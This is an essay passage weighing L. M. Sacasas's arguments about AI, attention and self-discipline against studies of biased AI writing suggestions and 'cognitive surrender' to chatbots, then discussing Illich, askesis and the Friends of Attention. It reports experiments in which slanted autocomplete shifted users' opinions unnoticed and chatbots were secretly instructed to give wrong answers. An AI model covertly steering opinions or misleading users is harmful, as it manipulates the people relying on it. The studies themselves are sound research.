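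In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing, and those who saw AI suggestions in its favour ended up nearly half a point closer to that view on a five-point scale. The shift also appeared among the roughly 30% who accepted none of the suggested words. In the second, the researchers measured 1,097 people's opinions weeks beforehand, then assigned each person one of four topics, including fracking and the death penalty. Opinions again moved toward the position the suggestions favoured, while the control group's did not. Warning people about the bias, before or after they wrote, made no difference. Most participants thought the assistant was balanced and denied that it had influenced them.

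This is the best evidence for Sacasas's claim that careful people can change without knowing it. The result for people who accepted no suggestions needs some caution, because they chose to refuse them and may have differed from the others to begin with. Charley Johnson goes too far when he concludes that "the medium is doing the work, not the information". The form did matter, since live suggestions moved people more than a list of the same arguments. But opinions moved in whichever direction the researchers had slanted the text. If content mattered as little as "the stenciling on the casing of an atomic bomb", another of McLuhan's comparisons, liberal and conservative suggestions would not have pushed people in opposite directions. Pope Leo's sentence about those who devise a technology fits this result better than McLuhan's does.

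The researchers also didn't test Steven Johnson's method, which is to finish a draft and then ask an AI what is missing. Their participants saw phrases appear as they typed. Charley Johnson may be right that an AI's answer to "what am I missing?" also reflects somebody's choices about what matters, but a human editor's answer does too.

### Cognitive surrender

The second study, *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026), introduces the term "cognitive surrender" for something many critics fear, adopting an AI system's answer with minimal scrutiny. It distinguishes this from cognitive offloading, in which someone delegates part of a task but keeps reasoning. Across three experiments, 1,372 people answered seven questions of a kind that tempts people toward a wrong answer. In the best-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball.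 Most people immediately think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

Participants could ask a chatbot for help, and hidden instructions made it give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one. In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 had the chatbot. In the third, some participants got 20 cents for each correct answer, a lottery entry, and feedback after every question on whether they were right.

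| Share of questions answered correctly | Without AI | AI available and right | AI available and wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Third experiment, no rewards or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Third experiment, rewards and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

The most quoted figure is that people who consulted the chatbot when it was wrong followed it 73% of the time. This overstates its influence, because many of them would have given the same wrong answer anyway. In the first experiment, wrong advice lowered accuracy by 14 points, and people asked for it on 53% of the questions where it was available. If the chatbot affected only those who asked, it lowered their accuracy by roughly 27 points on the questions where they consulted it, which is still a lot. Shaw and Nave also infer surrender from people's answers, so someone who checked the chatbot's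 reasoning and found it convincing would still count as having surrendered.

People also gained from the chatbot. It was wrong about half the time in the first experiment, yet people with access scored about 51% on average, compared with 46% for those without. On these figures, access would raise scores whenever the AI was right more than about 36% of the time, if people kept using it the same way. Today's systems do far better than that on such puzzles. Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to a better reasoner can be sensible.

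Care made a difference as well. Rewards and feedback raised the rate at which people rejected wrong advice from 20% to 42%, and people who scored higher on a short intelligence test or said they enjoyed hard thinking were less likely to surrender. Sacasas is therefore wrong to call care "beside the point", though the bottom row of the table partly supports him. The motivated participants did better in every column, but wrong advice still lowered their scores by about 19 points, compared with 12 for the unmotivated. The comparison is imprecise because each person answered only one question without AI in that experiment. Daily life also offers much less feedback than the experiment did, since nobody tells a manager within seconds that she has chosen the merely safe option.

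The finding closest to Sacasas's concerns comes from the first experiment, where people with the chatbot rated their confidence at 77%, against 65% for those without it. The chatbot users' confidence did not fall significantly as they received more wrong answers. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that people who received AI advice were less ready to admit ignorance, even when accuracy was rewarded. The advice in those experiments was almost always wrong by design, so they don't show how people respond to an AI that is usually right. Higher stakes seem to help people treat the advice as information and keep their own judgement. The waiting that Weil recommended is harder with a fluent answer on the screen.

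### Lasting change

Sacasas's claim is about what years of use do to a person, but Williams-Ceci and her colleagues measured opinions only in the short term, and Shaw and Nave's participants used the chatbot in a single session. Neither study can show whether the effects fade by the following week, build up with repetition or make people warier.

*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) links generative AI to students spending less time on mathematics problems and retaining less of what they learned, a decline that calculators and search engines did not produce. The pattern varied with age and supervision. The paper interprets the decline as surrender on the scale of a population, but it infers this from how students performed. If supervision makes a difference, the conditions in which students use AI matter, as people who call it a tool have argued. Forgetting some algebra is also a less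 serious loss than becoming worse at judging.

Some evidence also comes from skilled adults. Shaw and Nave cite a 2025 study which suggested that doctors who used AI during colonoscopies had become worse at doing them without it. The study was observational, so something else may have changed in those hospitals. If the loss is real, the idea of surrender doesn't capture it, because a doctor can supervise the machine properly on every patient and still get less practice at finding growths unaided. Sacasas has a similar complaint about GPS, although Shaw and Nave use GPS as an example of harmless offloading. His worries include skills that people hand over deliberately and for good reasons.

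A proper test would give some people AI for a year, keep it from others and then compare how well both groups judge without it. But the second group would be hard to shield from AI, because its members would still read search results, job applications and colleagues' emails that AI had helped to write. This indirect exposure is the part of Sacasas's claim about an environment that is hardest to deny.

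## Can people recover their attention by their own effort?

If AI reaches people through other people's emails and job applications, self-discipline seems to offer them little protection. Sacasas gave another reason to distrust self-discipline in "The Pathologies of the Attention Economy" (2022), where he argues that those who tell others to concentrate may serve the same interests as those who distract them. He takes the idea from Yves Citton, who wrote *The Ecology of Attention*, and from Jonathan Crary, whose *Suspensions of Perception* (1999) traces worries about attention to the nineteenth century.

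Sacasas says people live in an environment "manufactured to fracture our attention". He says those who profit from it treat the resulting inattention as a disorder and then devise techniques to discipline the people who have it.

The pattern is clearest in the factory. Machine work required people to repeat the same actions all day, and in 1902 the French sociologist Gabriel Tarde called the resulting exhaustion of attention "a new subtler form of torture". Employers regarded a worker whose mind wandered as a danger, although, as Crary points out, the way they had arranged the work made it wander. Much of the early research on attention served employers who wanted more efficient production. Factories also made more goods than people were looking to buy, so advertisers had to interrupt people. By 1910 psychologists had carried out hundreds of laboratory studies of attention in advertising,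 and one article dealt with the size of advertisements in streetcars.

Sacasas's modern example is schooling during the pandemic. When lessons moved online, many people doubted that young children should sit at a computer for hours. Others saw a chance to sell software that monitored whether the children were paying attention.

The "same interests" are less obviously at work in online lessons. A factory owner set the pace of the machine and also punished the man who dozed off beside it, so a single interest was behind both. With online lessons, a virus closed the classrooms, schools set the timetable and software firms saw a market. Only a category as broad as Crary's "configurations of capitalism" treats them all as one interest. The screen-time reports that phone makers build into their phones are a better example of the same interests at work. But Sacasas doesn't really need a single culprit,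 because a firm that sells monitoring software has no reason to ask whether a seven-year-old should be at a screen for five hours.

Citton applies the pattern to the attention deficit diagnoses of the 1980s and 1990s. In his view, doctors located the trouble in children's neurons and prescribed Ritalin, ignoring how much faster and fuller of information the children's world had become. Sacasas hesitates to describe everyone with an ADHD diagnosis this way, because no theory accounts for all the stories people have told him over the years. He is right to hesitate. If a drug helps a girl follow a lesson that is too long, shortening the lesson wouldn't prove that she never needed the drug.

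This pattern leads Sacasas to ask whose interests people serve when they try to improve their attention. A man who gives up his phone in the evening so that he can answer more email the next morning mostly benefits his employer. Sacasas hopes instead for "a modest liberation" from the system, but he also says that individuals will not undo the system by their own actions, so he has to explain why they should still make the effort.

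### Masks and doorbell cameras

Sacasas had given one reason for making a personal effort in The Convivial Society in 2020. People were saying that they would have to learn to live with COVID-19, and he thought the same was true of digital technology. He supports regulation and more humane design, just as he supported work on a vaccine, but he can't draft the laws, and contacting his representative won't help him next month. In the meantime he can wear a mask, which protects his neighbours as well as himself. In his view, depending on one another gives people more reason to take personal responsibility.

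Sacasas's example from technology is the Ring doorbell camera. The camera may never harm the homeowner, but when many households install them, they harm people the neighbourhood already treats as outsiders, and everyone trusts each other a little less. He concludes that the homeowner should refuse the camera for other people's sake, without waiting for collective action.

The comparison is somewhat weak because a mask blocks some of the wearer's germs whatever anybody else does, whereas a household that refuses a camera changes very little if the street's thirty-nine other cameras still film the pavement. For such cases Sacasas takes a different argument from Solzhenitsyn, whose rule for ordinary citizens under a repressive regime was to let the lie come into the world, "But not through me." The rule is about complicity, so it applies even when refusing achieves nothing. Neither argument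 is much of a reason to avoid scrolling alone at midnight, which mainly harms the person doing it.

### Austerity, askesis and friendship

Sacasas recommends what he once called "attentional austerity". He takes the meaning of austerity from Illich's reading of Thomas Aquinas. In that reading, austerity is a virtue that is part of friendship, or joyfulness, and rules out only enjoyments that are "distracting from or destructive of personal relatedness".

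Austerity in this sense differs from a limit on screen time. A father who watches a two-hour film with his daughter passes the test, while one who looks at a feed for ten minutes as she tries to tell him about school does not. Applying the test still takes judgement, since a good novel can also keep a reader away from the family for a whole evening.

In the June 2026 essay, Sacasas goes further and calls for "the training of our perception in an ascetical mode", which he says is a better response to AI than media literacy. In 2021 he told Hope in Source that *askesis*, the Greek root of "asceticism", simply means training, and that athletes do it as well as monks. He was drawing on a memo in which Illich argued that, from about the twelfth century, Western education trained the mind without regard for the desires and the body.

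Sacasas sees the same gap in media literacy. A course can teach people how to check a claim, but they must already want the truth and have the courage to find their own side wrong. Otherwise they may check only their opponents' claims and become more skilled partisans.

Illich wanted people to reclaim their senses because he thought they could not otherwise give up the techniques that obstruct friendship. Sacasas explains the connection in *The Skill of Hospitality*, drawing on Illich's 1996 radio conversation with Jerry Brown, a former governor of California. Illich pointed out that the pupil of the eye is named after *pupilla*, a little puppet, because people see a tiny figure of themselves when they look into someone else's eye. He believed that people receive themselves from their friends in much the same way, and only face to face. He added that hospitality requires a table. He thought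 that any political life still possible would have to start from friendship, whereas the ancients had expected good politics to lead to it, and he tried to cultivate friendships that were "disciplined, self-denying, careful, tasteful".

This makes askesis less private than it sounds, because the senses are trained for the sake of other people. But it takes several steps to get from looking hard at a painting to reviving politics, and Sacasas relies mostly on Illich's authority for them. He also gives few instructions, which will frustrate readers who want practical advice. He told Sam that he is at peace with leaving practical answers to others, because he thinks the rush to an answer is part of the problem.

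### A movement instead of willpower

The Friends of Attention, the coalition behind the 2026 manifesto *Attensity!*, are more willing to tell people what to do. They call the attention economy "human fracking", after the drilling method that breaks up rock to release oil and gas. In *Human Fracking and the Fight for Our Attention*, from Writer's Voice, Alyssa Loh, one of the book's editors, says that people are no match for a multi-trillion-dollar industry by themselves, "and that's okay". Her co-editor D. Graham Burnett wants to turn private shame into collective anger. He says a mother whose fourteen-year-old can't put down her phone should stop thinking of herself as a bad parent and be furious at the companies that designed it to be hard to put down.

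The Friends model themselves on the environmental movement of the 1960s. Their programme consists of study, organising and "sanctuaries", which are places or times that people protect from the trade in attention. A library, the Sabbath or a café that bans laptops for the afternoon can be a sanctuary.

Sacasas could accept most of this. His three-step pattern explains where the shame comes from, and the Friends share his admiration for Weil. The Friends also depend on personal discipline more than their talk of a movement suggests. Burnett asks his Princeton students why they have all come to the same room when they could watch lectures online, and the students, not Burnett, propose restricting their devices. Each student then has to keep to that for twelve weeks, though it must help that the others are doing it too. Burnett's own comparison supports this. He says that in 1952 an interviewer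 would have told a young Black woman in Montgomery, Alabama, that she had no hope of changing anything. The bus boycott that began there three years later was a collective action, but it consisted of thousands of people each walking to work.

The Friends and Sacasas disagree more sharply about the devices. The Friends write in e-flux's *Machinic Attention and Its Adversaries* (2026) that phones "themselves aren't the problem," any more than steam engines were in the mills of the industrial revolution. They blame exploitation and think people with other motives would have built something good. Sacasas, following Illich, suspects that some tools do harm no matter who runs them. In September Sacasas (2026) posted a passage from *Tools for Conviviality* in which Illich says that when an enterprise threatens to destroy society, it no longer matters whether individuals, corporations or the state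 own it.

Each side is right about some technologies. Drivers would still forget how to find their way if a charity ran the GPS service. A feed can change a good deal when somebody alters the ranking, so it matters who sets it and what they earn from it.

Sacasas and the Friends also differ about what attention is for. The Friends say their movement won't tell people what to do with their attention, because it is their own. This is sensible for a coalition that wants both Zen practitioners and Catholics as members. But Sacasas values attention for what it unites people with, and he would not call someone free just because she chose her own distractions.

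Fifty-eight scholars, including Citton, take his side on that question. Their manifesto, *Beyond the attention economy, towards an ecology of attending* (Bombaerts, Hannes and colleagues, 2025, *AI & Society*), criticises business writers for treating attention as a commodity and lawmakers for treating it as a personal right. Its example of the second view is the European Parliament's 2023 resolution on addictive design, which called for companies to turn attention-seeking features off by default but also recommended "self-control strategies". The manifesto objects that this places a huge responsibility on individuals. It also argues that both views leave people's desires unexamined.

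The manifesto's alternative comes from Buddhism, where mindfulness is only one part of an eightfold path that also includes right speech and right livelihood. "Right effort", which comes just before mindfulness, means judging which states of mind are wholesome and encouraging those. This is close to Sacasas's askesis, since it trains desire and conduct as well as concentration. The manifesto states its purpose, to relieve suffering, more definitely than he states his.

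Unlike Sacasas, Bombaerts and colleagues hope that technology can help, for example by making people more aware of the moral assumptions they bring to it. Sacasas would probably ask who profits from that technology. Their own manifesto gives a reason for caution, since it quotes a 2001 business book advising managers that they will be ahead of their rivals if they remember that everyone has a "monkey mind", the Buddhist image for restless attention.

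Their most useful suggestion for Sacasas is that a right to attention might include a right to support in strengthening it. For example, a woman with two jobs can't spend three hours looking at a painting unless somebody gives her the time.

### If even the vigilant change

In the comments at The Convivial Society, a longtime reader who supports training perception asked Sacasas, if smartphones deform "even the most vigilant and virtuous user", "then what can training do?" Training makes sense only if it helps some people live better with these technologies than others do, and knowing what to refuse and when sounds very much like using them wisely. But the essay's last sentence seems to dismiss both the idea of wise use and the phrase "just a tool".

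One could reply that everyone changes but some change less. A runner in a smoggy city breathes the same air as his neighbours and may still have better lungs. Sacasas allows for this when he says people may differ in how well they resist cognitive surrender, but then he can't also say that care is "beside the point".

He had put this more carefully in his 2021 essay "Outsourcing Virtue". Carrigan (2021), in *The platform ecosystem as a field of temptation and the virtues required*, praised the essay for seeing that finding the truth is a moral problem as well as an intellectual one. In the longer version that The Point published later, Sacasas starts from T. S. Eliot's line about people who dream of "systems so perfect that no one will need to be good". He says digital media are systems so imperfect that everyone needs to be extraordinarily good. But he denies that they "necessarily" produce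 vice, and calls them a field of temptation. The reader's objection doesn't apply to this version, because people can resist temptation, and training may help them.

Both essays rely on Pascal's complaint that the Stoics thought people could always do what they can sometimes do. Suppose a man's phone tempts him a hundred times a day and he has a 99% chance of resisting each time. If the temptations are independent, he gets through a day without a lapse about 37% of the time. If he leaves the phone at home, he has to resist only once, in the morning, and succeeds on 99% of days. The technology writer Evgeny Morozov did something similar when he locked his phone in a timed safe, along with the screwdriver that could open the safe. Sacasas tells the story to show how much discipline people need to resist these devices, but it also shows how a person can manage with less discipline.

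Sacasas can therefore draw a real distinction between training and vigilance. A vigilant user keeps the device at hand and tries to judge well every time, whereas an ascetic arranges his life so that he has to judge less often. A reader could fairly answer that this arrangement is itself a wise way to use a phone. Agreeing would weaken Sacasas's argument only slightly, since he could still say that most advice about using technology well is advice to be vigilant.

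Pascal's point also counts against askesis, because nobody can keep up a hard practice forever either. Monks had a rule, a bell and one another to help them keep going. Other people can also help with another difficulty the reader raised, that to train your perception you must already be able to observe what is happening to it. A woman whose judgement is slowly changing may not notice, but an old friend might, unless the friend is changing in the same way.

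Sacasas had already rejected fatalism in *Do Not Resign From Life*, two issues before the essay that drew the objection. "The machine cannot make us yield our ground," he writes. A kite (the bird) has no reason to stop flying because aeroplanes are faster, and people have no reason to stop thinking or writing because a machine can do it too. They should do these things for the joy they bring. This answers part of the objection, since an hour of looking closely at something is worthwhile even if it changes nothing else that week. But it doesn't show that training protects anybody's judgement. Sacasas also grants that other people can turn the machine against us, which he calls "a different problem" and which the Friends of Attention want to solve.

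Sacasas knows that his remedy depends on other people. He told Sam that a household can do a few things about technology and a small community can do more. He admires the Amish, who decide together whether to adopt a tool because they think it changes a community the way a new species changes an ecosystem. They have a shared project and the authority to enforce their decisions, and he admits that most people have neither. Everyone else has to build a community while already making the choices it would help them make. In 2021 he told Hope in Source that opting out is hardest for people who are already badly off. A warehouse worker who gets his shifts through an app can't leave his phone at home, however well he has trained his attention.
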